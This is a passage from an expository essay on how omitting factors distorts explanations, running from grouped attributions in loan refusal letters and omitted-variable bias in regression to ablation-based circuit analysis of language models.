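There are more than 51 trillion ways to sort twenty items into groups, too many to test. With an additive model, checking whether any omitted group could reverse a refusal only requires adding up all the omitted contributions that lowered the score, because no group can have a larger effect in that direction. If the total had been −0.8, removing omitted factors could not have overturned the refusal at −1.0. The actual total is −3.0, so the letter has to mention something more, leaving only the question of how to describe it.

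This shortcut does not work when factors interact, but the number of tests can still be manageable. *Triplot* (Pękala, Woźnica and Biecek, 2021) builds a tree that first joins the most strongly correlated factors, then merges the resulting groups step by step, and shows the importance of the group formed at each step. A tree for twenty factors contains only 19 such groups. The tree could miss a decisive group whose members are uncorrelated, so one should also test groups that knowledge of the subject suggests.

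In their example of predicting footballers' market value, ball control and dribbling had a correlation of 0.95 and a joint importance of 3.83. A group of six other skills, including finishing and penalties, scored only 3.2. A reader who sees the scores at several levels can judge whether a conclusion depends on where one cuts the tree.

The worry that groupings are arbitrary is harder to dismiss, because a lender could choose groups that hide an influence. For example, it could combine income at +3.0 with the neighbourhood at −3.0, call the result "personal circumstances", and report a contribution of zero. Pękala and colleagues warn that effects can cancel within a group in their method too. The lender can guard against this by choosing its groups before it sees the contributions, and by giving separate positive and negative totals for any group with large contributions in both directions.

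Dividing a group's score by its size can also hide the group, since an average would shrink the neighbourhood's score from 3.0 back to 0.15. Gregorutti and colleagues divide by size when choosing which groups to keep in a model, because they prefer the smaller of two groups that are about equally important. *GRASP* (2026), a method for selecting features in patient data, scores a group by its members' average importance. Neither method was designed for writing refusal letters.

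In an example from Au and colleagues, one group has six features, two of which matter, and another has two features, one of which matters. The three features that matter are equally important, so the first group is twice as important in total, but dividing each group's importance by its size ranks the second group higher. An explanation of a decision should therefore use the total.

### Reporting a group as one item

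A group should appear as one item when its total could change the decision or is comparable to the factors already listed, and its members share something the reader will recognise. The members should also mostly push in the same direction.

Some groups can still be left out. Suppose another applicant scores +2.0 from income, debt and credit history, and has ten neighbourhood items at +0.15 each and ten at −0.15 each. The neighbourhood items add up to zero. Removing only the ten favourable ones would still leave a score of +0.5, which is an approval, so the lender can explain this decision without mentioning the neighbourhood.

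For the applicant refused at −1.0, the letter could say:

> Information about your neighbourhood lowered your score by 3 points in total, more than anything else. We used twenty measures, including local arrears rates and the age of the housing. Leaving out any one of them would not have changed our decision, but if we had left out all twenty, we would have approved your application. Your debt lowered your score by 2 points, and without it we would also have approved your application.

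This letter is short, but it gives the size of the group's effect and explains why no single measure in the group was decisive. It also states that the applicant would have been approved without the debt, so it includes the group without leaving out a factor that was decisive by itself.

If one member accounts for most of the group's total, the letter should name it. If local arrears contributed −2.62 and the other nineteen items −0.02 each, the neighbourhood would still total −3.0, but "information about your neighbourhood" would hide the measure responsible for most of it.

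Redundant factors also need their own wording. For the applicant with two guarantors, the bank could write, "You had two guarantors, and either one would have been enough." Naming only one would suggest that the approval depended on that person.

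## When an omission distorts the factors that remain

If the neighbourhood items are deleted from the lender's letter, its figure for debt is still correct, because the lender calculated it from the full model. But the figure can change if someone fits a simpler model without those items. It may then include part of the neighbourhood's effect, and a reader can't tell this from the simpler model alone. Analysts fit such models when they lack data on some factors, let a program choose a few important ones, or want to explain a complicated model by fitting a simple one to its outputs.

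### Where the omitted effect goes

Suppose an outcome Y depends on a kept variable D and an omitted variable Z. Leaving out constants,

Y = τD + γZ + noise

where τ is the effect of D when Z stays fixed, and γ is the effect of Z when D stays fixed. Suppose Z also tends to change with D:

Z = δD + remainder

The slope δ is how much higher Z is, on average, when D is one unit higher. The remainder is the part of Z that is uncorrelated with D. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

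Y = (τ + γδ)D + γ × remainder + noise

The last two terms are uncorrelated with D, so a regression of Y on D alone estimates τ + γδ instead of τ. The extra γδ is the omitted-variable bias. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, describe it as the omitted variable's "impact times its imbalance". If either is zero, there is no bias, so even an omitted variable with a huge effect doesn't distort the estimate for D if it is uncorrelated with D.

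Suppose the true effect of D is 1, and twenty other variables each have an effect of 0.2 and a slope of 0.3. Leaving out one adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the estimate is 1.06. Leaving out all twenty adds 1.2, so the estimate is 2.2, more than double the true effect. If ten of the slopes were −0.3 instead, the biases would cancel. If all the slopes were 0.3 but all twenty effects were −0.2, the estimate would be −0.2, which has the wrong sign.

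The figure of 0.06 applies when the omitted variables are related to each other only through D. Suppose they also share a source, so that their remainders correlate at 0.5. Dropping one variable and keeping the other nineteen then adds only 0.003, because the nineteen act as proxies for it, but dropping all twenty still adds 1.2. So here too, testing omissions one at a time can miss their combined effect.

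More data does not help, because it just brings the estimate closer to 2.2. That is the right number for someone who only wants to predict Y from D, since people with one more unit of D have outcomes 2.2 higher on average. But raising D by one unit while the other twenty variables stay fixed does not raise the outcome by 2.2.

### Why accuracy does not reveal the bias

It would be convenient if a distorted model also predicted badly, but often it doesn't. Delicado and Peña (2019), in *Understanding complex predictive models with Ghost Variables*, show that dropping a variable from a linear regression and refitting is equivalent to replacing that variable with the best prediction of it from the kept ones. The mean squared error therefore rises by γ² times the variance in Z that the kept variables can't predict. For one omitted variable with an effect of 0.2, when Z and D both have a variance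 of 1, this gives:

| Correlation between Z and D | Bias in the estimate for D | Rise in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.036 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.008 |

The more strongly an omitted factor correlates with those that remain, the more its omission biases their weights and the less it reduces accuracy. Among short models, one that predicts nearly as well as the full model can therefore have the most distorted weights.

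### How the Lasso drops small effects

The Lasso is a popular way to fit a linear model and shorten it at the same time. It chooses the weights that minimise

½ × (mean squared error) + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the inputs are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the Lasso moves every weight towards zero by λ, and any weight smaller than λ becomes exactly zero. With λ = 0.25, a weight of 1 becomes 0.75, and twenty weights of 0.2 all disappear. Analysts often then run an ordinary regression on the surviving variables to undo the shrinkage. If the dropped variables were correlated with D, this is where D picks up their effects.

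In *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls*, Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2012) proposed a remedy for a problem that arises when economists estimate the effect of one variable while controlling for many others. Their *Supplementary Appendix* (2013) explains the problem using a single control variable and a cautious significance test that behaves much like the Lasso. With 10,000 observations, the test keeps the control only if its estimated effect on the outcome is more than 3.9 standard errors from zero.

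Suppose the control correlates at 0.5 with D and its true effect is just under that cut-off. By the appendix's formulas, dropping it shifts the estimate for D by about 2.2 standard errors. A 95% confidence interval extends only about 2 standard errors each way, so it will usually miss D's true effect. With a million observations, the cut-off rises to 4.9 and the shift to 2.8 standard errors. The bias gets smaller, but the standard error shrinks faster, so the interval misses even more often.

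Correlation with D also makes a control's effect harder to estimate, so the test is more likely to drop the controls whose omission distorts the results most.

### Selecting twice

The remedy of Belloni and colleagues, called double selection, has three steps:

1. Use the Lasso to select the controls that predict D.
2. Use it again to select the controls that predict the outcome.
3. Run an ordinary regression of the outcome on D and every control selected in either step.

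A control now drops out only if it is weakly related to both D and the outcome. Since the bias is a product of those two relations, it is small when both are small. In the single-control case with 10,000 observations, a control that narrowly fails both tests shifts the estimate by about 0.15 standard errors instead of 2.2, and the shift shrinks as the sample grows. Analysts can also add controls they have other reasons to think important.

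Belloni and colleagues applied double selection to a 2001 study of the effect of abortion on crime rates in US states, which had used eight controls. The method selected eight to fourteen controls, depending on the type of crime. The most important addition was each state's initial abortion rate. With these controls, the estimated effect became too imprecise to tell whether abortion or some other lasting difference between states produced the original result.

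The method relies on sparsity, the assumption that a small number of controls captures nearly all of the confounding. Wüthrich and Zhu (2019), in *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods*, showed that substantial bias can remain even when this assumption holds. One of their simulations had 10,000 observations and 4,000 possible controls, of which only five mattered. The true effect of D was zero. Each of the five had an effect of 1 on both D and the outcome, but a standard deviation of only 0.05, compared with 1 for the noise. Both Lasso steps almost always missed all five.

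In that case, the bias formula gives an average estimate of about 0.012 when the true effect is 0. This bias is small in absolute terms but large compared with the uncertainty that the analyst reports. The standard deviation of the estimate is only about 0.01, so a 95% confidence interval would contain the true effect only about three-quarters of the time. When the controls had a standard deviation of 0.15, the method selected all five and the problem disappeared.

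Twenty small omitted variables are harder for double selection to handle than five. The theory behind the method requires k × ln(p)/√n to be close to zero, where k is the number of controls that matter, p the number available and n the number of observations. This value was 0.41 in the simulation, which had five relevant controls, and would have been 1.66 with twenty.

Wüthrich and Zhu also studied how eligibility for a 401(k), an American workplace pension, affects household wealth. Among 9,915 households, those eligible had $35,670 more on average. With all 167 controls in the regression, the estimate fell to $6,752, and double selection gave a similar $6,624. But in random samples of 400 to 1,600 households, double selection could be badly biased.

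When there are fewer controls than observations, Wüthrich and Zhu suggest an ordinary regression on all of them, with standard errors designed for many controls. The confidence intervals are somewhat wider, but there is no selection step that could drop a control. The same approach works for explanations, where an analyst can fit the model with every available factor and then shorten the list without changing the remaining entries.

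### How strong an omitted variable would have to be

Nobody can control for a variable they haven't measured. Cinelli and Hazlett's sensitivity analysis instead asks how strong the unmeasured variables would have to be to overturn the conclusion. It describes their strength with two shares. R²_D is the share of the variation in D, after accounting for the measured controls, that the omitted variables explain. R²_Y is the share of the outcome's variation they explain, after accounting for the controls and D. Then

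size of bias = standard error × √( df × R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D) )

where df is the number of observations minus the number of estimated coefficients. Collecting more data raises df but lowers the standard error, and the two changes cancel.

From this they derive a robustness value. If the omitted variables explain less than this share of both D and the outcome, they can't account for the whole estimated effect. With f equal to the estimate's t-value divided by √df, the robustness value is

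½ × ( √(f⁴ + 4f²) − f² )

One example is a survey of refugees from Darfur. People who had been injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on an index of support for peace that runs from 0 to 1. The documentation of *sensemakr*, the software for this method, gives a robustness value of 13.9% for reducing this estimate to zero and 7.6% for making it statistically insignificant. Even if omitted variables explained all the remaining variation in the outcome, they would still need to explain 2.2% of the remaining variation in who was injured to eliminate the estimated effect.

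Such percentages are hard to judge without a comparison. The attackers singled out women, so Cinelli and Hazlett use gender as a benchmark. An omitted variable as strong as gender would explain at most 0.9% of the variation in who was injured and 12.5% of the variation in the outcome. By the formula, that would lower the estimate from 0.097 to about 0.075. An omitted variable would therefore have to be considerably stronger than gender to explain away the estimate.

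The analysis also covers many omitted variables acting together, which matters for small factors. In the case where the estimate was 2.2 and the true effect was 1, the robustness value is 78% if D, the noise and each of the twenty omitted variables have a variance of 1 and the omitted variables are related only through D.

| Omitted variables considered | Share of D explained | Share of the outcome explained | Bias |
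|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9% | 2% | 0.06 |
| All twenty | 66% | 42% | 1.2 |

Someone who considered the twenty variables one at a time would dismiss each of them. Together they still fall short of 78%, as they should, because D does have an effect. But they account for more than half of the estimate, so a high robustness value doesn't mean that a study has estimated the size of an effect correctly.

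The benchmark is the weakest part of the argument. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that there are many ways to define how important omitted variables are relative to measured ones, and that each leads to a different check. Cinelli and Hazlett warn that a common informal way to compare them can mislead, and derive a formal bound to replace it. Even with this bound, the calculation cannot show whether a strong enough omitted variable exists. Judging that requires knowledge of the subject, such as how the attackers chose their victims.

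The method now extends beyond linear models. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) describes a 2022 result by Chernozhukov and colleagues. The bias is again the average product of two errors that the omission causes, one in predicting the outcome and the other in the weights that isolate the effect of interest.

### Which omitted causes a diagram must show

Researchers often draw their assumptions as a causal graph, where an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. No graph can include every cause. The usual rule is that a cause of only one variable in the graph can be left out and treated as part of that variable's noise, but a common cause of two or more must be shown. If nobody has measured the common cause, a double-headed arrow between the variables it affects can represent it.

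The rule follows from the bias formula. If an omitted variable affects only the outcome, it has no slope on D, so δ is zero. If it affects only D, it has no effect on the outcome once D is fixed, so γ is zero. A common cause of D and the outcome normally makes both δ and γ non-zero.

Two omitted causes that look separate can have a common source. Suppose the age of local housing affects only the lender's decision, and local wages affect only how much debt people have. Both depend on where the applicant lives, so the address is a common cause of debt and the decision. The graph has to include it, even though each factor alone seems safe to treat as noise.

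The direction of the arrows matters too. Suppose debt determines where people can afford to live, and the neighbourhood then affects the outcome. In that case, the estimate of 2.2 correctly gives debt's total effect, including the part that passes through the neighbourhood. The same data could produce 2.2 under either graph, so the regression can't show which interpretation is right. Controlling for more variables isn't always safer, because adding them indiscriminately can create or increase bias, as Cinelli and Hazlett note.

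The rule holds for estimates of general effects, but not for explanations of single decisions. An analyst could treat the neighbourhood as noise if it were unrelated to debt, but the lender would still have rejected the applicant because of it.

### Surrogate models and LIME

A surrogate is a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complicated one to explain it. Omitted-variable bias can affect it in the same way, because the formula holds whether or not the equations describe real causes. Suppose a lender's model gives debt a weight of 1 and each of twenty neighbourhood items a weight of 0.2, and each item has a slope of 0.3 on debt among past applicants. A surrogate that uses only debt, fitted to those applicants' scores, would give debt a weight of 2.2. It could predict the scores fairly well while more than doubling the weight that debt has in the lender's model.

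LIME avoids this problem because of how it creates its data. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the standard version for tables of numbers, which works as follows:

1. Divide each feature's range into bins, four by default.
2. Create artificial applicants by drawing a bin at random for each feature separately, then a value within that bin.
3. Run the model on each artificial applicant, and give more weight to those who share more bins with the real one.
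4. Fit a linear model to the results. Its inputs record whether each feature is in the same bin as the real applicant's.

Since LIME draws each feature separately, debt and neighbourhood are unrelated among the artificial applicants, even if they are correlated among real ones. The weighting keeps them unrelated because each weight is a product of separate factors, one for each feature. The slope δ is therefore zero, and omitting the neighbourhood from the surrogate would leave the coefficient for debt unchanged, apart from sampling noise. The drawback is that LIME runs the model on combinations of features that may never occur.

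A surrogate can be unfaithful even when it has no omitted-variable bias. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that when the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and features the model doesn't use get a coefficient of zero. But for models built from decision trees, LIME can produce misleading artefacts. Its explanation can also change completely when an applicant crosses a bin boundary, and some settings for how quickly the weights fall with distance can make a coefficient vanish.

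### Interactions missing from a list

Even a list computed from the full model can mislead if it has no place for interactions. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition of low dimensional structures*, give the example

score = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂

where both inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and correlate at 0.3. For someone with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the SHAP value of x₁ is exactly zero, so any rule for shortening the list would drop it. Yet x₁ contributes +0.4 by itself, and its half of the interaction with x₂ contributes −0.4. Hiabu and colleagues report these parts separately by splitting a model into one function for each feature and one for each combination. An exact calculation is practical only when the model combines a few features at a time.

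### When working hours stand in for sex

The same decomposition can be used to remove a feature from a model without refitting the model. Hiabu and colleagues simulated salaries that depended on working hours and sex. Everyone earned 1 unit for each weekly hour, and men earned 20 more. Men worked 40 hours on average and women 30, so the average pay gap was about 30 units, 10 from hours and 20 from sex itself.

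They trained a model on both features, then tried two ways of removing sex. They trained a new model on hours alone, and they deleted every part of the original model that involved sex, which amounts to averaging its predictions over men and women with the same hours. They also did this with a real census dataset, where the model predicted income from more features. The table gives the median difference between predictions for men and women.

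| Data | Full model | Refitted without sex | Sex removed from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated salaries | 29.79 | 29.79 | 10.57 |
| Census data | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

In the simulation, refitting the model without sex left the gap unchanged, because hours predicted sex so well that the new model could reproduce the whole gap from hours alone. Removing sex from the full model without refitting worked, because that model had already estimated separate effects for hours and sex, and the removal didn't change the effect of hours. On the census data, refitting closed nearly half of the gap, so a proxy doesn't always replace everything that an analyst removes.

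The second approach assumes that sex affects hours and that both affect pay. Hiabu and colleagues treat the 10 units that come from hours as legitimate, but they acknowledge that the true causal structure is generally unknown. If employers gave women fewer hours because of their sex, those 10 units would also reflect discrimination.

An explanation that lists hours as the refitted model's only input would be true, but it would attribute the whole 30-unit gap to ten extra hours, or 3 units an hour, when each hour added only 1. Anyone explaining the model should add that hours also stand in for sex, and that this accounts for most of the gap between men and women.

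## Circuits in language models and the components they leave out

Researchers who explain how a language model works internally also leave out most factors, which in this case are parts of the network. A language model consists of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to the position the model is working on, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. A circuit is a subset of these parts and their connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. They test such claims by ablation, which means replacing a part's output with a reference value and seeing how the model's answer changes.

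### Three tests for a circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The circuit they found contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

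They scored the model by how much higher it rated the right name than the wrong one. Let F(M) be the average score of the whole model M, and F(C) the average score of the circuit C when they ablate every other head. They proposed three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit, where ∖K means "with K removed".
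- **Minimality:** for every component v in the circuit, there is a set K of other circuit components for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The whole model scored 3.56 and the circuit differed from it by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the score. Wang and colleagues used each head's average output on similar sentences with three unrelated names as the reference value. This kept information about grammar but not about which name was repeated. Setting outputs to zero instead gave noisier results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the average.

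Completeness is meant to catch omissions that faithfulness misses. Suppose a model contains two copies of the same circuit and answers correctly if either one works. An explanation that includes only the first copy is perfectly faithful. Removing that copy from both the explanation and the model leaves nothing in the explanation, but the model still answers correctly, so the explanation is incomplete.

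The minimality test also accounts for duplicate groups of heads. If the explanation includes both copies, removing a head from one has no effect while the other remains, so the test removes other heads before measuring each head's effect. Every head in Wang and colleagues' circuit passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the model's score.

Nobody can check completeness on every subset of a circuit this large. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, and testing each one requires running both the circuit and the model. With 100 sentences per subset, that is over 13 billion runs, and every extra head doubles the number.

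Wang and colleagues therefore tried a sample of subsets. The circuit did well when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. Testing only random subsets would have made the circuit look complete. But when they built subsets one head at a time, choosing heads to maximize the mismatch, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score.

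Leaving out more components can improve a circuit's faithfulness score. A simpler circuit that left out several kinds of head, including two "negative" heads that make the right name less likely, scored within 0.1 of the model. It therefore looked more faithful than the full circuit, even though tests with random subsets were enough to show that it was incomplete.

An incomplete circuit can still be useful. The one Wang and colleagues found suggested that the model would make more mistakes if both names appeared twice. When they added a sentence that repeated the right name, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They acknowledge that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

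### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the score fell by only 5% because other heads began copying the name instead. The researchers added eight of these "backup name movers" to the circuit.

Backup heads are a form of redundancy, but unlike the second guarantor, whose backing was in place from the start, they do not normally move the right name to the output and start doing so only after the ablation. The ablation therefore changes how the remaining parts behave, so the 5% drop greatly understates how much the name movers contribute when the model runs normally. Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, may be the cause, but they did not test this.

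Whether an explanation can leave out the backup heads depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to know how the model arrived at "Mary" can mostly ignore them, but someone who plans to stop the behaviour by disabling the name movers needs to know about them, because they would make the plan fail.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers usually prefer the smallest circuit that works, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four, using a toy network with two yes/no inputs, x₁ and x₂. It has six components:

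v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0

The network combines all six components by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output is x₂. Each circuit in the table also computes x₂.

| Type of circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
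| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit shows another way that testing components one at a time can mislead. Removing v₂ or v₃ alone breaks the circuit, so each looks essential. But they only cancel each other, so removing both is harmless. The lender's neighbourhood items have the opposite problem, since each looks unimportant alone but together they are decisive.

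The earlier algorithm for finding a sufficient reason needed only one pass, because adding factors to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Circuits don't generally have this property. For example, the component v₁ works alone but fails when v₂ is added.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass of deletion finds a subset-minimal circuit under a stricter definition of faithfulness. The circuit must match the model to within a set tolerance for every input in a continuous range, and for every value that the omitted components could take across an input range at least as wide. The ways those values can combine must also meet a technical condition.

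They tested these guarantees on small image classifiers. When they checked circuits only on sampled inputs, between 9.5% and 46.5% stayed faithful over the whole surrounding range of inputs, depending on the dataset. Circuits built with a proof at each step all stayed faithful and were slightly larger. For handwritten digits, the average size rose from 12.6 to 15.8 neurons, but the time needed rose from 0.3 seconds to about ten minutes. Current tools for such proofs can't yet handle the largest models.

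### Showing the unexplained part

Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, show some of what they leave unexplained. Each graph traces one output of a language model back through features, internal patterns that often correspond to something recognisable. The features come from a more interpretable replacement for the model's MLPs. This replacement doesn't reproduce the MLPs' outputs exactly, so the graph includes error nodes to represent the difference. Like the bottom row of SHAP's waterfall plot, an error node shows the size of a contribution but not what makes it up.

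A full graph is too large to read, so the software estimates how much each node influences the output, directly and through other nodes, and prunes the least influential nodes. These estimates use absolute values, so the default 80% cut-off described earlier is a share of the estimates' total magnitude, not of the output.

### Heads that matter only in groups

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) describe a behaviour that depends on many weak components. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Their prompts list short sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after complaints, and the model has to label a new sentence. They studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which each have 3–4 billion parameters.

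Their account of the process has four main steps:

1. About twenty "writer" heads store the type of each example sentence at its label.
2. A signal that some label has appeared more than once makes it easier for later heads to read the labels.
3. About ninety "reader" heads find the labels of examples that match the new sentence and copy them.
4. About two dozen "brake" heads push against whichever label appeared most recently.

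The margin in this study is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. A margin of 0 means the model gives both labels the same probability, and a margin of 2 means the correct label is about seven times as likely as the other.

Gao and Gao ablated each of the 288 heads in the last twelve layers of Llama, one at a time. No single ablation moved the margin by more than 0.12, and 271 moved it by 0.03 or less. They then ranked the heads by these effects and removed the top-ranked ones together. They ran the same kind of test in Qwen.

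| Model | Heads removed together | Change in margin | Same number of random heads | Largest change from one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24 brakes | +1.90 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Llama | 20 readers | −0.56 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 24 brakes | +1.39 | +0.22 | +0.13 |
| Qwen | 20 readers | −0.74 | +0.02 | −0.09 |

Any cut-off above 0.12 would have dropped all 288 Llama heads, including a group that shifts the margin by 1.90. The 95% interval for that shift is wide, from 1.12 to 2.67, but even its lower end is far above the result for random heads. When the prompts had six examples instead of twelve, the brakes' effect in Llama fell to 0.57, and removing the readers had no detectable effect.

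Adding the heads' separate effects could account for much of the brakes' effect, since 24 heads at 0.12 each would give 2.88. But addition fails in two layers of Qwen. Removing the heads outside the circuit together lowered the margin by 0.36 on one type of prompt, although their separate effects summed to −0.01, which would have made the group seem safe to leave out. Some heads lowered the margin only while the others were present.

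An explanation of a correct answer may need to include the brakes, even though removing them raises the average margin. The readers favour recent examples, and without the brakes the model tends to favour whichever label came last. If that label is wrong for the new sentence, the brakes may be part of the reason the model still answers correctly, which the average margin doesn't show.

### Why selection and testing need separate prompts

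Gao and Gao chose each group of heads using one set of prompts and measured the group's effect on a new set, because the selection itself could otherwise create an apparent effect.

Suppose none of the 288 heads had any real effect, and each measured effect was random noise with a standard deviation of 0.015. The 24 highest measurements would average about 0.028 by chance. If effects add, removing those heads together on the same prompts would appear to raise the margin by about 0.66. The expected change on fresh prompts would be zero.

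The fresh prompts rule out lucky selection, but they came from the same pools of sentences, so they do not show that the groups matter on other tasks. The study covers only choices between two labels, with short sentences and at most twelve examples.

Within that task, much of the account carried over to other models. Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of twenty readers with those from a matching prompt that had the opposite answer. This reproduced about 60% of the difference between the two prompts in Qwen, all of it in SmolLM3 and about half in Llama. They also found readers and brakes in Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The strongest reader's share of the margin fell from 22% to 15% as the models got larger.

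One link was less consistent. When labels repeated, removing the heads that detect repeated labels weakened the signal in all three models, but Gao and Gao consider the effect on the answers established only in Qwen.

### When a circuit does better than the model

Gao and Gao then ran the reverse test in Qwen, which has 1,152 attention heads. They kept the named heads and replaced the output of every other head with one from another prompt that used the same pair of labels. The table shows how far the margin moved from its value in the intact model. That value was 0.55 for labels such as "foo" and "bar" and 1.14 for rarer made-up words such as "zorp" and "quil".

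| Heads kept | Change with "foo" and "bar" | Change with rarer words |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.69 | −0.95 |
| Random set of about 79 | −0.65 | −0.98 |
| 79 named heads | −0.28 | −0.47 |
| 189 named heads | +0.89 | +1.26 |

Gao and Gao summarise the result for 79 heads as about 60% of the margin, but the shares calculated from the table are 49% and 59%. When they used average outputs as the reference value instead, the shares were 60% and 77%.

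With only the circuit's 189 heads, the margin was more than twice that of the intact model. The other 963 heads must therefore have been lowering the margin on balance, so the circuit leaves out something important, even though the larger margin may look like a success. In the lender's case, debt and the twenty neighbourhood items are enough to guarantee a refusal, but they total −5.0, while the applicant's score was −1.0. Someone who saw only those factors would think the applicant had been far from approval, because the list omits income and credit history.

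Wang and colleagues' formula for faithfulness measures how far a circuit's score is from the model's, in either direction. The 189-head circuit's score differs from the model's by 0.89 and 1.26, while the score with no heads kept differs by only 0.69 and 0.95. By this measure, the 189-head circuit is less faithful than an empty one, although it is much better at the task. The 79-head circuit is the most faithful of the three.

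Gao and Gao call the 189-head circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because the excluded heads in those layers no longer help the correct answer on balance. This is a reasonable claim about which heads support the answer, but it is weaker than Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, which requires the circuit and the model to behave alike when the same components are removed from both. Gao and Gao also did not run the conditional version of the minimality test.

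The test also replaced outputs only at the final position, where the model produces its answer. The model ran normally at all earlier positions, including those where the writer heads store information. The test therefore shows that the named heads can read the stored information, but not that the named writer heads are enough to store it.

The extra 110 heads came from prompts with ordinary words as labels, such as "animal" and "food". On these prompts, the heads found with made-up labels kept only about a quarter of the part of the margin that follows the examples. Adding the extra heads raised this to about 94%. Gao and Gao report that with made-up labels, the extra heads attend to the same places but barely affect the answer. So whether an explanation can leave these heads out depends on the labels in the prompt, even though the task is the same.

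### How the reference value changed the result

The results in the table depend on what replaced the missing heads. In one version of the test, Gao and Gao replaced each missing head's output with its average on ordinary text. The circuit then appeared to do nothing, because the margin fell to between −0.8 and −0.9 whether they kept the named heads, a random set of the same size or no heads at all. These averages were so unlike the heads' usual outputs that the later layers could not work properly, so the test could not distinguish a good circuit from a bad one.

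Another mistake made the circuit look better than it was. The prompts were stored in order, with each set of sentences appearing once for each pair of labels. When Gao and Gao took replacement values from the next prompt, that prompt often contained the same sentences with different labels and the same correct pattern. The heads they thought they had removed were therefore still supplying useful information. On "foo" and "bar" prompts, the 79-head circuit seemed to beat the intact model by 0.49. With properly matched replacements, it fell short by 0.28. The error of 0.77 was larger than the intact model's margin of 0.55.

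When the labels were ordinary words, the same mistake had the opposite effect. The next prompt used the same two words the other way round, so the replacement values pushed towards the wrong answer. Correcting the mistake reversed one of the results for SmolLM3.

A report of a circuit test should specify where the replacement values came from. "We replaced the other heads' outputs with their averages" isn't enough, because the averages could be over ordinary text, all the test prompts, or prompts with the same labels.

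### Why three strong heads could not replace seventeen

Gao and Gao say there are so many readers because each head is too weak. No head in Qwen directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a direct contribution of 1.3 would need at least seven heads. If strength were the only limit, amplifying a few readers should have the same effect as using all of them.

Doubling the outputs of three readers raised the margin by 0.40 with rarer words and 0.25 with "foo" and "bar". Doubling three random heads raised it by 0.04 or less. The next experiment tested whether amplifying the three readers could compensate for removing the other seventeen in the group.

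| Change to the readers | Rarer words | "foo" and "bar" |
|---|---|---|
| Remove seventeen | −0.89 | −0.50 |
| Remove seventeen and multiply the other three by 4 | −0.46 | −0.44 |

Amplifying the three heads recovered about half of the loss in one case and an eighth in the other. Multiplying by 8 made the results worse. Gao and Gao conclude that the other seventeen heads carry information that these three lack, so an explanation can't treat the three as representative of the group.

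This reading is plausible, but amplification has side effects. Even with all twenty readers in place, multiplying the three by 8 lowered the margin, presumably because later layers received unusually large inputs. Some of the failure to recover at 4 could have the same cause. Gao and Gao also predicted that removing the seven heads with the largest direct effects would lower a margin of 0.68 by 0.3 to 0.5, but it fell by only 0.16, with an interval that included zero.

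### Counting heads, paths or connections

Some steps of in-context learning rely on only a few attention heads. In Qwen, two heads carry 40% of the information about which type of sentence the model has to label. When the correct answer switches, 14 heads account for half of the direct change in the output, and 46 account for 80%. An explanation could reasonably name the first two heads individually and describe the heads that directly change the output as a group.

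How concentrated a computation looks also depends on what one counts. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) divide a network's output among paths, each running from an input to the output through one unit in every layer. A unit's contribution is the sum of the contributions of all the paths through it.

They used the method on image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, not on language models. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they examined a neuron that was active on pictures of the digit 3 but had almost no net effect on the network's score for "3". The neuron had 16,384 paths to the output, many of them strong, but the positive and negative ones nearly cancelled. Ranking neurons by net contribution would leave this one out despite its strong effects in both directions.

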